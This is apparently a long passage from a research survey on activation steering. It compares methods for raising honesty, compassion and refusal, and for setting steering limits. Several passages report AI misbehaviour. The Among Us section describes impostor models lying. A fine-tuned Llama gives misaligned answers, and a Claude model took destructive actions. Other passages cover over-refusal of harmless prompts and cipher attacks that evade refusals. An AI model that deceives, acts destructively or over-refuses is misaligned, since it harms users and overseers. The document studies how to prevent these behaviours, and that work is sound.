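| Compassion | No steering | 25 | 88 | 82.2% |
| Compassion | Additive | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
| Compassion | Target | 75 | 91 | 78.3% |
| Compassion | Mirror | 71 | 95 | 82.1% |

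With good instructions and no steering, the model scores 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion. All three methods recover most of the lost compassion. Mirror steering recovers slightly less than the other two, but it has the highest coherence and barely lowers the MMLU score.

For honesty, the target rule reduced Llama's knowledge more than additive steering did, even though it leaves tokens above the boundary alone. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to ordinary text having low projections on Llama's honesty direction, so the rule treats much of that text as dishonest and moves it to the distant target. On the invented scale, an exam token at 3.9 would move by 38.1 with the target rule and by 0.8 with the mirror rule. This explanation accounts well for the difference between the two rules and fits the results on Qwen, where the target rule for honesty changed MMLU by only about 0.6 points.

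The methods also rank differently on Qwen. Additive steering raised honesty the most, from 31 to 80, compared with 66 for the target rule and 54 for the mirror, so a developer who cared only about honesty would choose additive steering.

One objection to these comparisons is that mirror steering preserves ability partly because it does less. A weaker additive push might reach the same honesty score of 62 with a similar loss of ability. The paper doesn't compare the methods at equal honesty, but its test of a third trait, toxicity, is relevant. Herbster and colleagues told Llama to be abusive, steered it away from toxicity, and had a judge compare steered and unsteered answers to ordinary instructions. A win rate of 0.5 for the steered answers means that steering made no difference. With additive steering, the rate was 0.37 at the weakest strength tested and fell to 0.06 at α = 3. At every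 strength tested, it stayed between 0.44 and 0.51 with the target rule and between 0.49 and 0.53 with the mirror.

For toxicity, even weak additive steering did more damage than either alternative. The paper also claims that additive steering removes toxicity only at strengths where ordinary answers have collapsed. This claim is less certain because the toxicity scores come from layer 26 and the win rates from layer 29.

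### Honesty in other situations

Herbster and colleagues also tested the honesty direction on MASK, outside the mistake scenarios it came from. On Llama, the score rose from 53.6 percent to 81.2 with the target rule, 77.1 with additive steering and 75.5 with the mirror. On Qwen, it rose from 63.2 percent to 78.8, 78.4 and 76.0, in the same order. The differences between the methods are small compared with the improvement. Most of the benefit on this test seems to come from the direction rather than the rule for applying it, though the choice of rule has more effect on what the model loses.

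A second test used a version of Among Us, a game in which impostors lie to the other players to avoid detection. Steering only the impostors toward honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49 percent to 95 percent with the target rule and to 80 percent with the mirror rule. The researchers attribute this to honesty because they say neither rule measurably reduces ability. But the target rule lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points. If the researchers used the same setting in the game, some of the impostors' losses may have come from playing badly. The mirror result is better evidence that honesty caused the losses, since that rule lowered the score by only about 3 points.

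Correcting honesty also didn't fully correct the model's other misaligned behavior. The researchers trained a copy of Llama on risky financial data, which made it misaligned on unrelated questions. The training lowered its MASK honesty score from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. The target and mirror rules raised the score to 79.4 and 74.6 percent, respectively, but only reduced the share of misaligned answers from 40.7 percent to 24.2 and 20.8 percent.

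### Repetition over several turns

Problems that are minor in one answer can build up over a conversation. To test this, Herbster and colleagues had one copy of the model play the user while another, with steering and bad instructions, played the assistant. For honesty, they ran 20 conversations of five turns, in which the user asked about a different part of a concealed failure each time. For compassion, they ran 40 conversations of ten turns with a distressed user.

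All three methods kept the desired trait high throughout. They differed mainly in how much the model repeated itself, which the researchers measured by counting sentences that closely resembled earlier ones and short sequences that had already appeared. Repetition rises in any long conversation, so they compared each method with an unsteered model. On Llama, additive steering caused the most repetition, target steering less and mirror steering the least. In the honesty conversations, mirror steering led to about as much repetition as instructing an unsteered model to be honest.

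Additive steering toward compassion also made the model repeat itself within a single answer. On Llama, the share of repeated four-token sequences rose from about 4 to 18 percent by the ninth turn, and coherence declined over the conversation. The effect probably builds up because a constant push favours the same words on every turn. The mirror rule kept repetition stable. It stops acting once the tokens are above the boundary, so it is less prone to this problem.

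### Is it worth measuring the projection?

When steering is moderate, using a clamp, which measures the projection first, may make little difference. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared additive steering with a clamp for making a model follow its system prompt when the user's instructions conflicted with it. With the two methods matched to give similar projections, the score for following the system prompt peaked at 0.530 with additive steering and 0.522 with the clamp. The clamp's main advantage was preserving coherence at extreme strengths.

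This doesn't conflict with the results from Herbster and colleagues. A clamp moves every token to the target, even tokens that need no correction. The mirror rule leaves those tokens alone, which is why it does little harm on ordinary text. Leaving them alone seems to matter more than setting the projection exactly.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) also considers clamping but recommends additive steering because it is simpler and needs less computation. The saving in computation matters little once a model is running. Herbster and colleagues measured 60.9 milliseconds per token without steering, 60.6 with additive steering, 60.8 with the target rule and 61.3 with the mirror. The differences are within noise because one projection takes very little computation compared with 80 layers. They measured only one conversation at a time, so the differences could be larger when a server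 handles many at once.

### Where a ceiling would help

A floor raises a token only to a set minimum, so a floor alone creates little need for a ceiling. A ceiling is useful after a push, or when the unsteered model already shows too much of a trait.

In the worked example, pushing by 4 and then applying a ceiling of 8 gives 5, 8 and 8. The ceiling prevents the extreme values of 9 and 11, but the good tokens still end up higher than they started. Applying the ceiling before the push would do nothing, because all three tokens start below 8.

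*A Coin Flip Per Token* combines a push with upper and lower limits on the projection. The upper limit should stop the push from amplifying a trait beyond its natural range. But every steered condition used this limit, along with a repetition penalty and a step that restores each activation's original length, so the results don't show what the upper limit contributed. The three safeguards together didn't prevent over-steering, because fluency still got sharply worse beyond the chosen strength.

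Restoring an activation's original length can also undo part of a limit. Suppose an activation has length 10 and a projection of 1, and a clamp raises the projection to 6. The activation's length is now about 11.6, and scaling it back to 10 shrinks the projection to about 5.2. Anyone who needs an exact floor has to check the projection after rescaling.

An upper limit also has to be set at the right level. Clamping held Phi-3 Mini's refusal feature at an exact value, but at the higher setting the model still refused most harmless WildGuard prompts.

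The most interesting untested use of a ceiling is on a model that nobody is steering. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, showed raised positive emotions before destructive actions. A ceiling on "peaceful" or "relaxed" might make it stop and think more often, without constantly steering it away from calm, which made Claude Sonnet 4.5 harsh with users. The ceiling would have to lie within the model's natural range, so it would sometimes reduce calm in conversations where calm was harmless.

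## Changing the push to suit each input

Methods that set a floor or a target projection use only one number, the token's position along the trait direction. Two activations with the same projection therefore get the same push, even if one comes from a prompt much like the training examples and the other from a maths problem. Some methods also use other information about the activation, such as its distance from known examples, to strengthen, weaken, cancel or redirect the push.

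### As far as the examples reach

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) calculates a separate strength for every token and layer. The method first collects activations from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour, and measures how far each one is from their centre. It then uses the largest push that keeps the steered activation within the distance that covers 95 percent of these examples.

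The researchers use the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much the examples vary along it. A shift of 2 therefore counts for more in a direction where the examples hardly vary than in one where they vary widely. Such distances become unreliable in thousands of dimensions, so the researchers keep only the main directions of variation, which together account for 40 percent of the total.

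Suppose an activation has two coordinates, its projection on the trait direction and some unrelated property. The desired examples centre on (6, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 both ways. If they follow a bell curve, 95 percent lie within 2.45 of the centre. These three tokens have the same projection but get different pushes:

| Token | Push | New projection |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 7.4 | 8.4 |
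| (1, 2) | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| (1, 3) | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The token at (1, 0) travels through the middle of the allowed region to its far edge. The token at (1, 2) crosses the region off-centre, where it is narrower. The token at (1, 3) can't enter the region by moving along the trait direction, so the formula moves it as close to the region as it can get.

The rule is less cautious than it sounds. It pushes a token at (6, 0) by 2.4 to the edge, even though that token is already a typical example of the trait. It limits the push on unfamiliar inputs but doesn't withhold it, so the token at (1, 3) still gets a push of 5 despite differing from the examples in a way that steering can't correct.

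Vogels and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on three open-ended tasks. On their scale, 1 means steering corrected every answer that lacked the behaviour, and a negative score means it spoiled answers that already had it. Averaged over all models and tasks, the method scored 0.54, compared with 0.32 for a fixed push equal to the difference of means. Its perplexity was slightly worse, at 4.7 compared with 4.3.

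Nearly all the advantage came from the tasks on hallucination and on preferring a quick reward. On the refusal task, the fixed push scored 0.84 against 0.86 and had lower perplexity on all six models. Making the fixed push 50% stronger still did little for the other two tasks, but it cut the refusal score on the smallest Llama model from 0.73 to 0.05. Neither fixed strength suited all three tasks, but the comparison included only those two, and a developer could also choose a fixed strength for each task.

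The third method in the comparison, in effect a floor, averaged only 0.18 with a perplexity of 7.7. On the refusal task, it reduced one Gemma answer to fragments of the word "here". The researchers had calibrated the floor on a spam-filtering task, so the failure may reflect a badly set floor more than a problem with floors in general.

### A trust region around the activation

Another way to limit the push is a trust region, an idea from optimisation. Many algorithms choose each step using an approximation that is accurate only near the current point. The trust region is the area around that point where the algorithm relies on the approximation, and no step may leave it.

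D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, apply this idea to models that accept images and video. They compute a refusal direction from text alone, because unsafe images are harder to collect. The radius of the trust region is the distance from the activation to the nearer of two group centres:

R = min(‖h − μ_acc‖, ‖h − μ_ref‖)

Here μ_acc and μ_ref are the mean activations for text prompts that the model accepts and refuses. If the activation has a positive projection on the refusal direction, the method moves it by R along that direction. Otherwise the method doesn't change it. The step doesn't depend on the size of the projection, so an activation with a barely positive projection still gets the full step.

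The radius doesn't guarantee that the activation stays near known examples, because the step follows the refusal direction and may not lead toward either centre. The inputs least like those examples also get the largest pushes. Suppose the centres are at (−2, 0) for accepted prompts and (2, 0) for refused ones. An activation at (1, 0) is 1 away from the refused centre and moves exactly onto it. An activation at (1, 6) is 6.1 away from that centre, so it moves to (7.1, 6), far past both centres.

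Images cause a further problem because their activations point toward refusal regardless of content. D'Incà and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average activation for randomly coloured images, which have the features of an image but no content. Without this correction, their method made the 8-billion-parameter Molmo2 refuse to caption 99.2 percent of safe images. With it, the model refused 7.3 percent of safe images and 68.1 percent of unsafe ones, compared with almost none of either before steering. On Qwen3-VL, refusals of unsafe images rose from 14.2 to 78.5 percent, and refusals of safe ones from 0.1 to 2.2 percent. The researchers also tested the method without the gate and without the choice of layer, but not without the trust region, so we can't tell how much the trust region contributed.

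### Almost no push on harmless prompts

A limit on length still leaves harmless prompts exposed to some steering. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, calculate the push from the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh

where λ is the steering strength and Δ is a matrix. They choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction, r, for harmful ones.

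To get the zeros, they restrict Δ to the null space of the harmless activations, which is the set of directions along which those activations have no component. Suppose activations have two coordinates and all the harmless training prompts lie on the horizontal axis, at points such as (3, 0) and (5, 0). The null space is then the vertical axis, and a matrix restricted to it ignores the first coordinate. If harmful prompts have a second coordinate of 2 and r is (−1, 3), the following matrix does what is needed:

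Δ = [0, −0.5; 0, 1.5]

The semicolon separates its two rows. It turns (3, 0) into (0, 0), which is no push, and (3, 2) into (−1, 3), which is the full refusal push. For any other prompt, the push is half the second coordinate times r:

| New prompt | Activation | Share of the full push |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and similar to the training prompts | (4, 0.1) | 5% |
| Harmless but unusual | (4, 1.5) | 75% |
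| Harmful and plainly worded | (4, 2) | 100% |
| Harmful but disguised | (4, 0.4) | 20% |

In practice, activations from harmless prompts vary at least a little in every direction, so an exact null space may not exist. Sheng and colleagues instead treat the directions in which these activations vary least as the null space. Harmless prompts therefore still get a small push, which grows in proportion to λ.

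They compared this with adding the refusal direction to every prompt. The attacks in the table are seven kinds of prompt designed to get around refusals, and the harmless prompts come from XSTest.

| Model | Steering | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts answered | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Constant push | 100% | 4.0% | 65% |
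| Llama 3.1 8B | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Constant push | 100% | 71.6% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 24.7% | 82.0% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Constant push | 99.4% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 79% |

As the steering strength λ increased, the models refused more attacks of every kind, while their usefulness scores stayed level. Between λ = 0 and λ = 0.4, the activations of harmless prompts hardly moved, while those of harmful prompts shifted together in one direction. This trade-off is much better than the one in Joad and colleagues' sweep on Gemma, where strong steering made the model refuse nearly everything.

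AlphaSteer was weakest against an attack that hides the request in a cipher. Llama refused 63 percent of these prompts with AlphaSteer and all of them with the constant push. Perhaps an encoded request, like the disguised prompt in the example, has too little along the directions that Δ responds to. The researchers also say they don't know how well the method works on larger models or on large reasoning models.

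### Agreement with the trait and support from the examples

In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) steer an activation toward nearby desired examples and away from nearby undesired ones. They keep its length fixed and recalculate the direction after each of several small steps. Two factors between 0 and 1 scale the step size.

The alignment factor weakens the push when the activation already agrees with the trait. If c is the cosine similarity between the activation and the trait direction, the factor is

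s = 1 / (1 + e^(2κc))

where κ sets how sharply it changes. With κ at 5, an invented value, s is 0.95 when c is −0.3, 0.5 when c is 0, and 0.05 when c is 0.3. This works somewhat like a floor with a gradual boundary.

When the researchers removed this factor, steering toward truthfulness made Llama 3.1 8B's answers less informative. Some of that loss remained even with the factor in place. Steering then raised the share of true answers from 45.1 to 82.8 percent but lowered the share of informative ones from 97.6 to 84.9 percent. The share that were both still rose from 43.0 to 68.1 percent.

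The support gate weakens the push when the prompt is unlike the examples. It scores how far the prompt's last token lies from both the desired and the undesired examples, then finds the fraction q of reference prompts that are more familiar than this one. The factor is

g = min(1, (1 − q) / (1 − p))

where p is a threshold that the developer chooses. With p at 0.8, a prompt more familiar than a fifth of the reference prompts gets the full push. One at the 90th percentile of unfamiliarity gets half, and one less familiar than every reference prompt gets none. The method calculates g once, before the answer begins, so it can't respond if a long answer moves on to an unfamiliar subject.

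### A route that disturbs less

Researchers can adjust the direction of the push as well as its size. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* fixes how closely the steered activation must align with the trait. Many activations of the right length meet that condition, and the method searches for the one that least disturbs the directions the model uses heavily for ordinary text.

Suppose an activation of length 1 has no component along the trait, 0.6 along a heavily used direction and 0.8 along a rarely used one. A squared change is penalized nine times as much in the heavily used direction, and the researcher wants a cosine of 0.6 with the trait. Rotating straight toward the trait shrinks the other two components evenly, to 0.48 and 0.64, for a penalty of 0.155. Shrinking them to about 0.57 and 0.56 instead reduces the penalty to 0.066. The activation moves further in total,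 but it shrinks mostly along the rarely used direction, where changes are penalized less.

The gain over straight rotation was small. The paper steered four models away from refusal at a range of strengths and tested them on six benchmarks. Average accuracy was between 0.25 points lower and 0.33 points higher than with straight rotation. Steering was slightly more effective on three models and slightly less effective on the fourth. Accuracy on school mathematics was higher on all four, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but each benchmark had only 100 questions.

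The paper also reports accuracy up to 20 points higher than additive steering at equal effectiveness. Since straight rotation did almost as well as the full method, most of that advantage probably comes from fixing the length and alignment, not from the better route. The paper suggests that straight rotation may have done better in some cases because the search took overly large steps.

### Prompts unlike the examples

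The methods protect different things, and each depends on a set of examples to define what it protects:

| Method | Mainly protects | Examples it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Vogels and colleagues | Coherence | Prompts where the model already shows the trait |
| D'Incà and colleagues | Safe images | Accepted and refused text, randomly coloured images |
| Sheng and colleagues | Harmless prompts | Harmless and harmful prompts |
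| Dalili and colleagues | Abilities on unfamiliar prompts | Desired and undesired answers, reference prompts |
| *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* | Other traits and abilities | General text |

A prompt unlike the examples may get no protection. *AlphaSteer* tests an earlier method, CAST, which steers toward refusal only when a prompt's activation passes a similarity threshold. With CAST, the three models answered between 76 and 94 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts but scored 0 on both mathematics tests. Sheng and colleagues think CAST misclassified mathematics problems as malicious requests. A developer who tested only harmless prompts that sound dangerous would have missed this failure.

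The trust-region method had a similar effect with images. Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6 percent of safe images, but its accuracy on an exam with pictures fell from 50.8 to 38.2 percent. The other four models kept their exam scores. The method's effect on unsafe videos, which it hadn't used for calibration, also varied by model. Refusals rose from 28.8 to 88.2 percent on Qwen3-VL, but only from 4.7 to 11.9 percent on InternVL 3.5.

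Dalili and colleagues ran the most direct test of steering on unfamiliar inputs. They built four kinds of steering from TruthfulQA, then gave the steered Llama model questions on school mathematics and general knowledge. They ran each method with and without a simplified gate, which weakens the push on prompts far from the undesired examples. Arrows show the change from adding the gate.

| Steering | True and informative | School mathematics | General knowledge |
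|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
| Difference of means | 61.0% → 58.6% | 15.8% → 48.9% | 59.8% → 61.6% |
| ODESteer | 62.5% → 58.2% | 20.4% → 49.5% | 60.4% → 61.6% |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5% → 61.7% | 1.0% → 47.3% | 45.5% → 61.6% |
| Dalili and colleagues' method | 68.1% → 63.6% | 1.3% → 47.7% | 48.5% → 61.6% |

Only the gate's check on familiarity prevented the damage on mathematics. Without it, the two methods at the bottom did worst there, although both already weaken the push when an activation agrees with the trait. The activation for a mathematics problem can point away from truthfulness as the examples define it, and the alignment factor then makes the push strong.

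The gate restored the scores largely by switching the steering off. In a related test, the support gate kept an average of 7 percent of the push on mathematics and none on general knowledge. This protects ability but gives almost no benefit to someone who wants more truthful answers to those questions. These prompts may also have been easy to distinguish from TruthfulQA's, because they included worked examples in a different format. On two sets of trivia questions that shared TruthfulQA's instructions, the gate kept 30 and 50 percent of the push. At the gate's loosest setting, accuracy on one of these sets fell from 67.1 to 60.3 percent.

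The threshold also matters a great deal, and a setting that works well for one model can harm another. For the simplified gate, the threshold is a percentile of the distances among the undesired examples. Raising it from 98 to 99.5 on Llama increased true and informative answers from 65.5 to 69.2 percent, but cut the mathematics score from 47.5 to 11.6 percent. On Mistral 7B, a threshold of 98 produced 42.7 percent true and informative answers, compared with 36.9 percent without steering. Raising the threshold to 99.5 increased this to 59.5 percent, while the mathematics score stayed at about 36 percent.

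Using general text as the reference has a less obvious weakness. The collateral-damage method puts little weight on directions that are seldom active in that text. It could therefore underestimate the harm of disturbing a safeguard that operates only on rare prompts, such as the resistance to manipulation that Goyal and Daumé measured. Adding manipulative requests to the reference text might correct this, but only for the kinds of manipulation those requests cover.

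## Choosing and testing an operating range

Researchers who study steering usually start by asking which direction corresponds to a trait. A developer who wants to use that direction also has to set lower and upper limits on how far the model can move along it, and the right limits depend on the application. Extra caution that suits a public chatbot could make a tool for security researchers useless.

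Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the usual way of choosing a strength as ad hoc tuning, and the published rules often rest on little testing. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) picked the setting with the highest trait score among those with a coherence of at least 75 out of 100, but they tested each setting on only five questions.

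### A procedure for setting limits

The steps below combine published methods with inferences from failures described earlier. Each entry notes which is which.

1. Fix the unit of strength, preferably as a fraction of the activation's length. This is published practice, and Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses the average length at the steered layer. The first token of a prompt is best left out of such an average, because Aparin and Gaintseva found that its length is unusual in Llama and Qwen models.
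2. Measure the natural range on inputs from the intended use, separately for each kind of input. Measuring the range is published practice. Using the product's own inputs is an inference from Herbster and colleagues' results on exam questions.
3. Name a harm for each end of the range, and set the highest acceptable rate of each before seeing any results. For caution, the low end risks answering harmful requests and the high end risks refusing harmless ones. Goyal and Daumé chose related behaviours to check in advance, but requiring a harm at both ends is an inference. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, offer a way to find candidates. Using only unsteered text, they predicted whether steering would raise or lower other behaviours, and were right in 68 to 78 percent of the cases they flagged.
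4. Sweep the strength both toward and away from the trait, until the text breaks down at each end. This is published practice. For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues find the widest window in which the text holds up, then test five evenly spaced strengths inside it.
5. Score the trait and each harm separately. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, do this with 15 measures, including fluency, relevance, exam accuracy, bias and resistance to attacks.
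6. Compare each limit with the unfavourable end of a confidence interval, not with the measured rate. Raj does this for exam scores. Extending it to harms such as over-refusal is an inference.
7. Freeze the setting and test it again on new prompts, long conversations, unfamiliar inputs and hostile users. Raj tested new prompts, Herbster and colleagues long conversations, Yang and colleagues unfamiliar languages, and Goyal and Daumé manipulative requests. Running all four tests on one frozen setting is an inference.

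### How often a chosen setting holds up

Raj steered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters toward and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. For each of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, Raj looked for the strength that had the largest effect but lowered scores by no more than 1, 3 or 5 points on any of three exams, using the lower end of the confidence interval to measure the drop. Raj then kept that strength fixed and repeated the measurements on new questions.

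| Allowed loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Held up on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

At the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour as intended, so nearly all the failures were on the exams. Some of these may be false alarms. Suppose steering turns 1.5 percent of answers from wrong to right and another 1.5 percent from right to wrong. The average score would not change, but with 1,500 questions the confidence interval would still reach 0.9 points below zero, almost the whole 1-point allowance. Raj also notes that cautious intervals may partly explain why few settings survived at 1 point.

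Steering strengths that passed the three exams could still harm other abilities. With an allowed loss of 3 points, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 10 points on average, although the test had only 64 questions and the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations. Raj had chosen the strengths using two-choice questions, and some effects disappeared when the models wrote freely. When Raj steered toward refusal, the refusal score fell slightly, from 2.62 to 2.51 on a scale from 0 to 4. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj steered toward it or away from it. Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Developers whose products write paragraphs should therefore set steering limits by testing on paragraphs.

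Steering works less well on inputs unlike those used to build the direction. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, built directions from two-choice questions and found that steering with them made no clear difference on realistic user prompts. They also used an automated search to find inputs that reversed the steered behaviour, though they think users are unlikely to write such inputs by chance. Yang and colleagues built their directions from English examples and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The trait often carried over, but relevance and fluency declined more than they had in English.

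The sweep should also include a plain prompt that asks for the trait. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, and no steering method made the model express the target more strongly than their prompting method did without causing more side effects. Their targets were concepts from a list of sparse autoencoder features, so the result may not apply to honesty or caution, but a developer can test whether it does with little effort.

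### A caution direction at five strengths

Suppose a developer tests a caution direction on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The harmful prompts disguise their purpose, so even a careful model answers some of them. The rates below are invented, and strength is a fraction of the average activation norm. The upper bounds come from 95 percent Wilson confidence intervals, a standard method for proportions.

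| Strength | Harmful requests answered | Upper bound | Harmless requests refused | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 40% | 46.9% | 0% | 1.9% |
| 0 | 25% | 31.4% | 1% | 3.6% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 19.5% | 4% | 7.7% |
| 0.10 | 8% | 12.6% | 8% | 12.6% |
| 0.15 | 5% | 9.0% | 20% | 26.1% |

The developer will accept answers to at most 20 percent of these harmful prompts, which rules out the unsteered model. The strengths that remain depend on the over-refusal limit and on how the developer treats uncertainty:

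| Over-refusal limit | Using measured rates | Using upper bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | None |
| 10% | 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.05 |

If the developer goes by measured rates, as Joad and colleagues' selection rule for refusal does, a 5 percent limit on needless refusals allows only a strength of 0.05. A 10 percent limit also allows 0.10, which the developer would probably choose because it lets through fewer harmful answers. The chosen strength therefore depends on the developer's tolerance for needless refusals, even when the model is the same.

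The upper bounds rule out the stronger setting again, since its true over-refusal rate could plausibly be 12.6 percent. If the limit is 5 percent, they rule out every setting tested. An acceptable strength may still exist. If the true over-refusal rate at 0.05 is 4 percent, the developer would need about 1,825 harmless prompts to show that it's below 5 percent. Showing that a rate of 8 percent is below 10 percent takes about 865. The developer could also try a strength between 0 and 0.05, where over-refusal should be lower, but the model might then give too many harmful answers.

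A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which prompts were sampled. If the 200 harmless prompts all came from a list of dangerous-sounding questions, the interval doesn't apply to requests for recipes. It also doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. If the developer tests many strengths and keeps the best one, some of its apparent advantage will be luck, so the retest needs prompts that weren't used to choose it.

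### Natural ranges and safe ranges

Keeping each trait within its natural range is not a substitute for the sweep, because a model's ordinary behaviour may already be the problem. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the unsteered Llama 2 7B Chat scored 85 percent for sycophancy. Keeping that model within its usual range would preserve the sycophancy. In the invented example, the unsteered model answers a quarter of the harmful prompts, and the only acceptable settings are away from zero.

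Useful settings can also lie well outside the natural range. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models to do simple word tasks, and the vectors that worked were much larger than any natural change in the activations. Steering this strong can still be selective. On Llama, the vector for the right task had a normalised effect of 0.82, while four other vectors of the same length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. On Qwen, however, the effect was not selective, because three comparison vectors worked at least as well as the right one.

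The right limits for a trait can depend on the situation. Steering toward calm reduced misconduct in one Claude model but made destructive actions more common in another. If one model showed both effects in different situations, no single limit on calm would suit all of them. A developer could set different limits for different tasks, but would then need to recognise the task reliably and test what happens when the task is misidentified.

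A harder problem arises when the same projection is associated with both good and bad conduct. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a user challenges the model's first answer, and the model sometimes abandons a right answer, which the paper calls caving, and sometimes corrects a wrong one. The paper builds a direction from the difference between cases where the model kept a right answer and cases where it caved. Steering Qwen3-4B along this direction reduced caving from 6.1 percent to zero but also reduced corrections from 13.8 to 1.5 percent, so accuracy didn't change.

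Removing the part of the direction associated with wrong answers gave the same trade-off. A limit on this projection can make the model more or less likely to stick to its first answer, but can't make it do so only when that answer is right. That would take other information, such as an independent check of the first answer. The evidence comes from one small model answering without written reasoning. The direction had little effect on Qwen3-8B, and on OLMo-2 7B it had no more effect than a random push.

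### Two traits at once

Limits that work for each trait alone may fail when a developer steers both at once. Suppose text stays coherent as long as the total push is no longer than 4, and a developer has approved a push of 3 for each of two traits. The combined push has a length of 4.2 if the two directions are at right angles and 5.8 if their cosine similarity is 0.87, both of which are over the limit.

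By contrast, pushing toward one of these similar traits and away from the other leaves the text fine, but the steering hardly does anything. The combined push has a length of only 1.5, and each trait moves by about 0.4 instead of 3.

Both problems occur in real models. Subbiah and colleagues tuned the steering strength for each writing style separately, aiming for a coherence of at least 75, and then combined the styles in pairs. Three of their methods kept the separately tuned strengths in some form, and average coherence fell to 37–48 on Qwen and 48–65 on Llama. Two other methods scaled the vectors to equal length and applied one shared strength. These kept coherence above 75, but trait scores were 20 to 40 points lower than when steering for one style at a time.

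Ogasawara and colleagues found interference between steering toward power-seeking and steering toward cooperation with other AIs, two directions with a similarity of 0.87. When they held the push toward cooperation fixed and also pushed toward power-seeking, the cooperation score was half its peak. When they pushed away from power-seeking instead, the score was about a fifth of its peak.

They also tried to make a model warmer and less sycophantic. Steering away from sycophancy alone reduced it from 85 to 46 percent, but warmth fell from 61.5 to 26.5 percent. Steering toward warmth as well raised warmth only to 30 percent. The researchers then gave each trait its own coordinate, so that changing one left the other coordinate unchanged. Warmth rose to 43 percent, still well below its original level, with sycophancy at 51.5 percent. They had almost no training examples that were warm without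 being sycophantic, so the directions may not separate the two traits in the way the developer wants.

Similar directions are only one cause. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* points out that researchers fit each direction to unsteered activations. Once a push at an early layer has changed what later layers receive, a direction fitted at a later layer may no longer match its trait.

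A developer can't rule out that steering one behaviour will affect another by checking that their directions are dissimilar. Ong and colleagues measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours on three models, and found a detectable effect in between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs. Similarity between directions explained at most 23 percent of the variation in these effects. A direction's similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its effect on refusal, so low similarity is not evidence that steering is safe.

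Two traits can also affect each other in opposite directions. Steering Gemma 3 4B to be thorough made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity is the same whichever trait comes first, so it can't predict both results.

Judging from the failures above, joint limits need their own sweep, and the number of settings grows quickly with each added trait. Five strengths for each of two traits make 25 settings, or 10,000 answers with 400 prompts per setting. Three traits make 125 settings and 50,000 answers. A developer could save work by testing only the settings near the intended one, but might miss a better combination elsewhere.

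### Do larger models tolerate more steering?

Hao and colleagues compared Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On questions similar to those used to derive the steering directions, the trait increased with steering strength up to about 2 on the smaller model and about 6 on the larger one. Coherence also fell more slowly on the larger model. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more robust representations.

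Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found a similar pattern when they steered the tone, topic and reading level of summaries from thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The larger models' summaries stayed coherent and faithful to the source at steering strengths that badly damaged those of the smaller models.

Both studies measured steering strength in multiples of the raw difference between two groups of activations. If that difference is smaller relative to the activations in a larger model, a strength of 6 on the large model could be about the same relative push as 2 on the small one. Hao and colleagues note that the large model's curve looks like the small model's stretched sideways, with the same peak, which is what a change of unit would produce. Their exam results also suggest that the large model tolerates steering less well. With directions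 built from 89 examples, the MMLU score rose by 3.7 percent on the small model and fell by 8.4 percent on the large one.

Aparin and Gaintseva avoided the problem with units by rotating every activation to a chosen angle without changing its length. At a cosine of 0.5 with the trait direction, perplexity rose 19-fold on Llama 3.1 70B and 8-fold on average across all seven of their models. At a cosine of 0.1, both figures were about 1.1. By this measure, strong steering damaged the large model more than average. Part of the gap may arise because the large model predicted text better before steering. If two models become equally bad at predicting a text, the one that started out better shows the larger rise.

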